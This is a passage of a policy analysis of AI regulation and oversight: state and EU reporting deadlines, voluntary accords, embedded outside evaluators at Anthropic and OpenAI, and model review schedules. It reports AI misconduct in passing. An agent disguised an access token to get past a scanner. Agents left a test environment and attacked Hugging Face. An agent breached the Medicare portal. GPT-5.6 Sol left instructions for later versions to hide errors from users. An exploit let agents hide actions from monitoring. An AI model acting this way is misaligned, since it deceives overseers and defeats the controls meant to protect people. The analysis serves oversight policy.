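| EU Code of Practice | Each model with systemic risk | When it goes on the market; again after material changes and, for the most capable models, every six months | The EU's AI Office | As above |

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. The statement lists the company, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models.

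### How firm the state deadlines are

A developer can replace California's three-month deadline with another reasonable schedule by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the state has to agree to the new schedule. The Illinois act also mentions agreement from the state agency, but the sentence is so awkward that this condition may apply only to later updates.

All three laws require a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise. The safety framework closes part of this gap, because it must describe how the company assesses risk from internal use, and the company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to make a new assessment whenever agents get wider permissions, that promise is legally binding, but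 if it promises only to keep the risk under review, the state has little to enforce. Delaney and colleagues point out that the California and New York laws set no minimum standard for these frameworks, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

The Illinois audit should make this harder to hide. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls in detail. But the audit is about compliance, so an auditor could correctly find that a developer had followed a weak framework without judging whether its models were safe. The act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer that hires an auditor early in 2028 might not publish the first report until 2029.

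Incident reports have tighter deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours after it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. If people are in imminent danger, all three states give it 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes thefts of model weights and losses of control only if someone is hurt or killed. The only other incidents that count are catastrophes and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

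The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal would probably not qualify, since nobody was hurt and the published accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. If it had qualified, the California deadline would have fallen by 27 August 2026, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to the Australian government. The incident in which OpenAI's model for long tasks disguised an access token to get past a scanner comes closer to meeting the last part of the definition. The company would still have to decide whether that incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

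The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million line. In Europe, a developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million. The state penalty clauses name only large developers, although smaller ones also have to report incidents and publish basic information about their releases.

### European reports and their updates

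The Code requires a developer to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report sets out the risk assessment and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent an interim version.

The developer updates the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its earlier justification. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* gives new tools and more computing power at the time of use as examples. Together with the six-monthly update for the most capable models, this rule comes close to the procedure Delaney and colleagues recommend for internal models, but its weakness is that the developer decides what is material.

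A developer can skip the six-monthly updates and the independent outside evaluation for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already fully assessed. To qualify, the new model must score at most slightly higher than the old one on relevant capability benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to raise the risk. The exemption is sensible for minor variants, but less so for a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

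Whether any of this applies to a model used only inside the company is uncertain. The Act covers general-purpose models when a developer places them "on the market", which seems to exclude a model that no outsider can use. Kwon and Casper argue that most internal models are covered anyway:

1. The Act defines putting an AI system "into service" to include supplying it for one's own use.
2. Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
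3. Developers usually have to connect an internal model to tools and company infrastructure, which makes it part of a system.

They also think the Act's exemption for systems built solely for scientific research would not cover a model used to speed up commercial development.

The argument is plausible but far from secure. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't bind them as an article does. The same recital excludes a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that writes the training code for next year's product is arguably essential to it, but a developer's lawyers would surely disagree. A company that uses the model only in American offices and on American servers could also claim that nothing has entered service in the EU.

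### The White House Accord and other measures

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it sets no review date that a regulator could hold a company to. Any firm dates would have to come from companies' agreements with outside evaluators.

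An executive order in June 2026 was also voluntary for companies. CSIS describes it as a framework for giving the federal government access to models before deployment. A stricter federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would ban developers from deploying a model without an official evaluation. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so Kwon and Casper conclude that a developer could use a powerful model internally for years without triggering the ban.

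In their 2025 versions, California's SB 813 would have let the state recognise private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither version set a review deadline for developers, but the bills could make competent auditors easier to find before the Illinois duty starts in 2028.

The federal government may override the state deadlines. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress replace them with a national framework. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a developer should write any review dates it wants to keep into its own policy.

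### A model released after six weeks

Suppose a large developer is covered by all four sets of rules and has signed the European Code. It lets its staff use a new model extensively from 1 March 2028 and releases it on 12 April. A second developer in the same position starts using a similar model on the same day but never releases it.

| Point in time | Model released on 12 April | Model never released |
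|---|---|---|
| During training | EU notice within two weeks of learning that training will pass the threshold | The same notice, if the EU rules reach internal models |
| 1 March, extensive internal use begins | Review under the developer's own framework; no state filing | The same review; no state filing |
| Next date for internal-use summaries | Confidential summary to each state | The same, and again every three months |
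| 12 April | Public report under the state laws; Model Report to the EU | Nothing |
| Later changes | New public report if the model is substantially modified; EU updates | Possibly a mention in the next summary |
| Yearly Illinois audit | Check that the developer followed its framework | The same check |

The law nominally requires a thorough review of the first model, but most of the documents are not due until the day of release. The earliest filing is the European notice, which shows only that a large model is coming. The three states require frameworks to describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but none of them defines "extensively". A developer could describe the first weeks of internal use as testing and conclude that the review was not yet due.

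The quarterly summary may also come too late. If the six weeks are equally likely to start on any day of a 91-day quarter, the chance that a filing date falls within them is 42/91, or about 46%. More often than not, the model will be on sale before the state receives any scheduled summary of the risk from using it internally. If the developer has arranged to report every six months, the chance falls to 23%. Even when a filing date falls within the six weeks, the summary may leave out a model the company hasn't finished assessing.

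Claude Mythos Preview had the same 42-day period of internal use. Its limited release would still count as deployment under the state laws, because Anthropic's partners received the model to use in their work. A developer that gives a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it has not deployed the model and does not have to publish a report.

### A model that is never released

The second developer never has to publish a report about its model. The public can read its safety framework and, later, a redacted audit. State officials receive confidential summaries, but not the underlying test results. If the EU rules do not apply, European officials may see only the framework and reports of any serious incidents.

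An internal model has no natural date for review. Kwon and Casper note that between two quarterly summaries, a company could fine-tune the model and connect it to new tools without any single change meeting the company's own definition of a material change.

State officials would also struggle to know what to ask for. Officials in New York and Illinois can learn from disclosure statements which companies are covered, but they can hardly request the tests of a model they don't know exists. They may depend on employees to tell them about it. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger, but the New York act has no equivalent protection.

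Some developers escape nearly all of these duties. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model well above the compute threshold and use it only for its own research. With no sales, it wouldn't be a large developer in any of the three states, so it wouldn't need a framework, quarterly summaries or an audit. A trigger based on research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would cover it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers could know before training that they are covered.

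Kwon and Casper suggest two other kinds of trigger for a review. One is based on a system's role, such as doing work the company relies on or having access to sensitive infrastructure. The other is a limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model internally. A compute limit is easier to check and harder to game, but a model can do serious damage in an afternoon, before reaching the limit. Access is probably the better trigger, because the company's systems record the day an agent first gets permission to change training code, and an auditor can look it up.

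### Multi-year plans

None of these laws requires a developer to submit its multi-year plan. A company's safety framework need not disclose which capabilities it intends to build, how much computing power it has ordered or how much of its research AI agents will do. The company could decide in 2027 to automate most of its research within a year and still meet every deadline in the table. State officials would first learn of the decision from a quarterly summary, after the agents had started work.

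There is good reason to leave plans out, because they contain trade secrets, and Kwon and Casper take seriously the risk that confidential material could leak through transparency laws or a breach at the regulator. The states already exempt summaries of internal-use risk from their public-records laws and could do the same for plans. They could also borrow from the Illinois audit rules, which let a developer make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. An auditor could then tell the state whether the safeguards were on schedule without the state holding the plan.

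Regulators' lack of expertise is a harder problem. Someone has to judge whether a security project will take one year or two, and a state emergency office is unlikely to employ people who can. New York and Illinois charge developers the cost of administering these laws, so recruitment is probably a bigger obstacle than money. If no competent person reads the plans, filing them could do harm, because a developer could later claim that the government knew its plans and didn't object.

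Plans are also vague and change often. If the law punished every departure from a plan, companies would file plans that committed them to nothing. But legislators need not make plans binding. SB 53 already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The same rule would suit forecasts, since it would not punish a company for honestly misjudging a date.

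The main argument for including plans is that regulators can ask questions earlier. A regulator who learns in 2027 that a company intends to run thousands of research agents in 2028 can ask about the monitoring while the company is still building it. Officials could also use a plan to identify which internal models to ask about, and compare the quarterly summaries with it.

It seems worth requiring large developers to report a few parts of their plans, but not to hand over the whole plan. Once a year, a developer could confidentially report the computing power it expects to use for training, the research tasks it intends to give to agents, and the dates by which particular safeguards will work. It would send a correction if any of those dates moved by more than three months. The regulator could ask questions but could not approve or reject the plan.

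New York could try this first. Its office may adopt rules that require additional reporting for safety and transparency. The act's examples mostly concern incidents and existing frameworks, so a court might decide that this power doesn't cover future plans. The office could then ask the legislature for the change in its first yearly report, due in 2028, since the report must include any amendments the office recommends.

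## Outside reviewers with continuing access

Regulators have few specialists who can judge a developer's plans. METR, Apollo Research and similar groups employ such specialists, but developers have usually given these groups access to a model for only a few weeks. An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff, systems and records.

The idea gained support after the attack on Hugging Face. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow AI development and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would use them too and give them "employee-like access" to its internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*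 (2026). Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November.

### Apollo Research's argument

In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems that arose earlier in its development, and that many risks lie in a company's procedures rather than in the model. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo's researchers are among those who think permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

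John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety group, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down. An outsider who sees only the score can't tell whether the model would generally let people shut it down or whether the developer trained it to pass that test. Outsiders could find out from the training data and test records, but companies are reluctant to show them.

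Models that can tell when they are being tested make the problem worse. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators therefore need to examine a model's internals as well as its answers.

The contrast with earlier practice is less sharp than Apollo's argument suggests. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. UK AISI describes another way to test earlier and more often, in which evaluators return when risk may have increased. They would test a model when it beat the previous best during training, when the developer added a major tool, or when someone else's research made its abilities easier to exploit. This would catch many jumps in capability without anyone working permanently inside the company. But the evaluators would rely on the company to tell them when something had changed, and they would see little of its procedures.

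### Problems that access can and cannot reveal

Continuing access helps most when an outsider needs to find or interpret evidence that already exists inside the company, and much less when someone must notice a fast or rare event as it happens.

| Problem | What an embedded evaluator could do | What the developer needs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave a test environment, as at Hugging Face | Ask before the test what the agents can reach | Network isolation and live monitoring |
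| A breach goes unnoticed, as with the Medicare portal | Ask whether anyone searches old runs for breaches | Automated searches and a rule for warning victims |
| A model learns to hide errors during training | Read training transcripts and test intermediate versions | Better training tasks and graders |
| Contractors use a model with its filters off | Compare the written rules with the actual settings | An alarm when a filter is off |
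| A model misbehaves once in a million sessions | Check that the monitors would notice | Monitoring of every session |
| An outsider steals the weights | Review the defences and the list of people with access | Stronger security |

The claim about Hugging Face is plausible but unproven. An evaluator would have had to examine that test environment, out of everything OpenAI was running, before the agents started. Once the attack had begun, only automated monitoring could have stopped it quickly. In the Medicare case, an evaluator could probably have helped most after OpenAI discovered the breach. OpenAI took at least 29 days to warn the Australian government, and an outsider who could publish information about incidents would have had good reason to press for an earlier warning.

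UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone who tested only the finished model might never have seen those instructions. OpenAI published the finding itself, so this doesn't show that its own staff would miss such behaviour. But an outsider with the same records could tell the public whether the company had reported all such behaviour it found.

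### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also provides for a team of six. The table compares METR's arrangement with Apollo's because Apollo has published the most detailed terms among OpenAI's four assessors.

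| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions |
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams can use | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to the claims |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Only agreed models and periods; OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
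| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | OpenAI authorises particular staff; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories that it defined beforehand | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
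| Comment on redactions | METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Reuters and Clubic report that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture at all, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists them as grounds for redaction. Clubic adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details when they matter enough to the assessment.

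METR did not get these terms easily. Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publication without long delays, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

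Anthropic plans three levels of evaluator. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is at the lowest. SecureBio investigates only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Newer partners start with less access while Anthropic checks that they are competent and can keep secrets. Apollo's freedom to publish its work at OpenAI resembles that of Anthropic's middle-level evaluators, but the scope of its work is closer to SecureBio's.

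OpenAI's other three assessors also have defined tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will use interpretability methods to monitor and debug training runs. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after post-training. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and, separately, test OpenAI's monitoring. The terms quoted by Mowshowitz let METR set its own priorities when examining the training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed.

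Apollo also accepted an unusual rule that it cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the team had switched off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it couldn't find those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publicly report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

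The rule protects OpenAI from published rumours, and the right to disclose a refusal discourages the company from refusing too often. But the rule could also discourage employees from talking, since a request for confirmation may reveal who raised the problem. Letting Apollo ask about a general subject, such as all interruptions to monitoring that month, would give employees some protection.

### The dispute over Altman's pledge

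OpenAI's agreements don't yet give evaluators the access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, a rule that doesn't apply to ordinary employees.

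Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, so he may have a grievance, but he knows better than most what those investigators needed. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of partners and expects their work to be valuable, but he reaches the same conclusion as Korbak about the pledge. He points out that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord without mentioning what Altman had said.

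OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said that OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models most relevant to important safety claims. This is a fair description of the technical access, since Apollo will see training rewards and intermediate model versions that many employees probably never look at. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

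But an employee who notices something strange in one project can follow it into another, which Apollo cannot do because its agreement covers only four claims. As of November 2026, OpenAI had not fulfilled the pledge. It could still do so after Apollo's four months by widening the scope and letting evaluators speak to staff in private.

### Access to multi-year plans

Neither arrangement clearly gives evaluators the developer's multi-year plan. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer, since all the company's full-time employees can read the unredacted Frontier Safety Roadmap and the METR team probably can too. The three excluded categories do not mention computing budgets or plans for future models. But METR's access is only roughly equivalent to that of a risk-assessment team, which may not see board papers or contracts for data centres.

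A separate METR study of Anthropic's research came closest to a plan review. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's report, lists the company's forecasts for future models among the information METR received. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR used its access to look a year ahead and saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress in algorithms, computing power or data, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Such forecasts help reviewers estimate when safeguards must be ready, but they do not show which research tasks executives plan to hand over to agents or what alternatives the executives considered.

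The evaluators at OpenAI have even less access. Apollo can examine only agreed models and periods, and METR's main task concerns one training run. None of the four is assigned to assess whether safeguards will be ready for the automated researcher OpenAI wants by March 2028. OpenAI could change this without granting full employee access. It could give one of them an additional claim to assess, such as that the necessary monitoring will be working before agents are allowed to change training code, along with the relevant schedules and budgets.

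### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so examiners work on site to spot dangerous ones in time. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect, and the largest difference is in the examiners' powers.

American law entitles bank examiners to see a bank's records and question its staff, and a bank that refuses faces penalties. Examiners report to their agency, which can lower the bank's official rating, restrict its business, fine it, remove its executives or order it to fix a weakness by a certain date. METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic, and the published terms do not oblige anyone to act on what it finds. METR can publish its findings, but bank examiners have to keep theirs confidential,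 so depositors may know nothing about a bank's problems until it fails.

Even examiners with strong powers can act too slowly. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. The following month, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of the bank and found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had been slow to recognize how much riskier the bank became as it grew. When they identified problems, they kept collecting evidence and seeking agreement among themselves instead of forcing the bank to act. In August 2022 they began preparing an informal enforcement agreement, but had not delivered it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

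Seven months is a long time in AI development, and an evaluator who waits for complete evidence about one model may finish after staff have moved on to the next.

Earlier inquiries also found signs of capture, in which supervisors start to see things the way the company they supervise does. In 2009, David Beim, a finance professor, examined why the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He described examiners who deferred to banks and staff who hesitated to contradict their superiors. The inspectors general of the US Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation studied the 2008 failure of Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history. The supervisor, which received up to 15% of its fee income from the bank, had repeatedly found weaknesses in the bank's lending but relied on management to correct them and took no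 formal action until 2008.

These cases show that even a public agency can become dependent on a company it supervises. AI evaluators face more pressure, since the developer chooses them and can decide whether to invite them back. The cases do not show that resident examiners are useless, because an inquiry into a failed bank reveals little about the failures that examiners prevented.

### Findings by December 2026

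The first public evidence from an embedded evaluation came from a smaller pilot at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher there from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found an exploit that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass its security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions.

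This is strong evidence that even two outsiders with deep access and three weeks can find serious weaknesses. It does not show how many weaknesses remained. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system while they worked, so their results apply to an older version.

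OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared 72 days after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions is therefore a clear improvement on the pilot.

METR's November work on Anthropic, which Sam McCandlish described as separate from the embedded team, offers more evidence about the value of internal data. In May, METR criticised Anthropic for drawing conclusions about research risk from a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. By the autumn, METR had test scores for unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies these as Models 2, 3 and 4, and reports that Model 4 finished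 training in September or October.

METR still received informal staff polls, in which employees using the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but it treated these answers as very weak evidence. The scores were more useful, mainly because they made it harder to dismiss the acceleration as a single jump. They raised the estimated acceleration only slightly, from 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 to 1.9 times, a difference well within METR's margin of error. METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

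Neither Anthropic's six-person METR team nor the four assessors in OpenAI's November programme appear to have published their own findings by the start of December.

### Staffing and the limits of six people

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a leading AI developer. He argues in Global Security Mag that Anthropic's comparison with banks weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks have whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of experience. He says employee-level access will give METR so many documents that it will spend most of its time keeping up with them.

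A rough calculation supports him where rare behaviour is concerned. Suppose six evaluators each read 50 agent transcripts a day for 80 working days, or 24,000 in all. If a dangerous behaviour occurs in one session in 100,000, their chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^24,000 ≈ 21%.

This assumes that they choose the transcripts at random and do nothing else for four months. They could achieve more by planting misbehaviour in some transcripts and measuring how often the developer's automated monitors find it. The pilot at OpenAI suggests that small teams can test controls well this way.

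Krell's objection still applies to the parts of the company such a team never examines, so every report should list them. Apollo Research acknowledges that outsiders can't match a developer's knowledge of its own training runs, but argues that they can contribute specialist knowledge of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. An outside group can spread the cost of that expertise across several companies if they invite it in.

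Developers probably need two kinds of team. A few generalists should stay for years, follow important decisions and notice when the developer doesn't follow its own policies. Specialists can join them for a few months to study a difficult question, such as whether training rewards deception. Anthropic has begun with something close to the permanent team and OpenAI with the specialists, so each could benefit from adding the other kind. The permanent team should grow as the developer runs more agents and gives them wider permissions.

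There may not be enough qualified reviewers for every developer to provide continuing access soon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment as a relatively new field that cannot replace a company's internal safety work. Developers have an interest in making these claims, but METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a few more contracts could badly overstretch its staff.

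### Access and confidentiality

Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators who also work for other developers could leak it. METR has separated its embedded team from its other staff, so that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work. In the OpenAI pilot, company staff accompanied the evaluators, who used company-issued devices that never left the building. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine technical safeguards that would let evaluators study a model's internals remotely without exposing the developer's data.

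*Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also need to keep some tests hidden from the developer, because a test loses much of its value if the company can train a model on it. This could be awkward for METR's team at Anthropic, which works on the company's hardware. The team should keep its private tests elsewhere, and the developer should agree not to read or train on the team's notes.

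For most risks, a developer can give evaluators the same access as its own safety staff, except for particular categories, as Anthropic does. If it instead lists what evaluators may see, as OpenAI does with Apollo, it has to know in advance which records will matter. Broad access should also include board decisions about computing power and automated research, at least for one or two evaluators who do not work on competitors' plans.

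Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with publication. Anthropic, for example, heavily redacted METR's November report. A second outside group could read the evidence that was redacted, under the same restrictions, and state publicly whether it supports the first group's conclusion. A second review would cost more and slightly increase the risk of a leak, so developers might reserve it for findings that could change a major decision.

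Evaluators also need a deadline for publication. For example, they could give the developer ten working days to answer a serious finding, then send it to the board, and publish at least a general description of it within 60 days. If publication would help attackers, evaluators could wait until the developer had fixed the weakness and they had checked the fix. The Silicon Valley Bank case is a good reason to set these deadlines before anyone has found a problem.

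### Independence and duration

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates. Those companies do give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who say METR is not truly independent of Anthropic, because both have ties to the AI safety movement. Shared views could lead evaluators to overlook some questions, but they don't always prevent disagreement. METR publicly rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research in May and disputed another part of Anthropic's reasoning in November.

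Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator and pays directly for this phase of the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business. That is a sensible rule. Accenture could still help Anthropic test its safeguards as a contractor, but Anthropic should not present the results as independent.

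To Mowshowitz, Goodfire's work for OpenAI also looks like contract work, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but a developer should not discuss buying a company that is evaluating it.

Anthropic believes the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work. A fund would help only if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluators, because a company could otherwise keep inviting the most lenient ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* cites some critics who compare private AI auditors with accountants who face conflicts of interest, and who think only state regulation will work. They may be right about enforcement,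 but a regulator could begin by appointing people from the existing groups while it builds its own staff.

Four months should be long enough for Apollo to assess claims about a few models, but it is too short to see whether the company keeps its promises or whether a repaired safeguard still works after the next upgrade. A permanent team could stay for at least a year at a time, with a new leader every two or three years to reduce the risk of capture. American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave their agency. Developers and evaluators could write the same restriction into their contracts. If a developer ends an arrangement early, it should let the evaluators publish the reason.

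### Power to delay a decision

Neither company's published terms let evaluators delay anything. At Anthropic, METR can warn executives and then the public, but the company can go ahead in the meantime. A public warning may have little effect if it comes after the company has started a training run or given agents access to its code.

If evaluators had a full veto, companies would have a strong reason to choose timid ones and tell them less. Evaluators who let a project continue would share responsibility for it, which could make them reluctant to criticise it later. They would also have to weigh the project's benefits against its risks, and they may have neither the expertise nor the authority to do so.

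It would be more practical to let the evaluators pause a decision for up to ten working days if they believed the company had overlooked a serious risk and the decision would be hard to reverse. They might do this before the largest training runs, before agents first get permission to change training code, or before the company publishes a model's weights. The board committee that the White House Accord calls for would hear the objection and could overrule it in writing. The evaluators could then tell the public that the committee had overruled them, without revealing confidential details.

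The company could still act immediately to contain an incident or repair a safeguard. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, which weakens the objection a company might raise that competitors would gain ten days each time. The board would soon stop paying attention to evaluators who used the power carelessly, so they would have good reason to use it only for decisions where ten days could make a difference.

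## A worked review schedule for one developer

An invented developer approves a multi-year plan on day 0. It starts training Model A on day 60, gives staff access on day 150 and releases the model on day 192. From day 210 its staff also use Model B, which the company never releases. Every six months the company publishes a report on all its risks. The first two reports have coverage dates on days 90 and 270, and each appears 30 days later. The 42 days between internal use and release match the real interval for Claude Mythos Preview, and the other dates are hypothetical.

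### The calendar

The table lists the reviews this developer would finish if it reviewed each decision before taking it.

| Day | Event | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Executives approve the plan | Plan review, including whether the safeguards for internal use will be ready by day 150 |
| 60 | Training of Model A starts | Review of the run's containment, monitoring and training tasks |
| 90 | First coverage date | Periodic report, published on day 120, which can describe the training run but not the model's use |
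| 150 | Staff start using Model A | Review of Model A with the permissions that staff and agents will have |
| 192 | Customers get Model A | Release review, which can draw on 42 days of internal use |
| 210 | Staff start using Model B | Review of Model B with its permissions |
| 270 | Second coverage date | Periodic report, published on day 300, on both models |

Now suppose the developer relies on only one kind of review. The next table shows when it would complete a review that covers each model's internal use.

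| Only review in place | Model A | Wait | Model B | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release review | Day 192 | 42 days | Never | No end |
| Periodic report | Day 300 | 150 days | Day 300 | 90 days |
| Off-cycle update within 30 days | Day 180 | 30 days | Day 240 | 30 days |
| Review before internal use | By day 150 | None | By day 210 | None |

The report published on day 120 doesn't cover Model A, because staff were not yet using it on day 90. If the company relied on periodic reports alone, customers would have the model for 108 days before a report covered it.

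The off-cycle update takes 30 days only if our hypothetical developer notices at once that Model A is riskier than its predecessors. If noticing took more than 12 days, the developer would finish the release review before the update. Delaney and colleagues' 14-day limit would bring the update forward to day 164, if the developer recognised immediately that the old safety case no longer held.

Reviewing a model before internal use removes the wait, but the review itself takes time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a single time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs could in theory finish in a day, but METR often has to restart them, and people then check whether the model cheated. If the whole review takes two weeks, reviewers have to start on a late checkpoint by day 136, or staff have to wait until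 day 164 to use the model. An 11-week investigation like METR's at Anthropic, if it began on day 150, would end on day 227, five weeks after release. An investigation that long should therefore start before the model exists and concentrate on the company's procedures.

A stricter or faster release review would not help with Model B, because Model B is never released and so never triggers a review. The Indian Express reports that two of the three unreleased Anthropic models that METR studied finished training after the August report's coverage date. A company can therefore produce more than one unreleased model within a six-month reporting interval.

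### How long a change waits for a periodic report

Suppose a company publishes a report every *T* days, and each report appears *d* days after its coverage date. A change that happens *u* days after one coverage date waits *T* − *u* days for the next, and then *d* days for publication:

wait = *T* − *u* + *d*.

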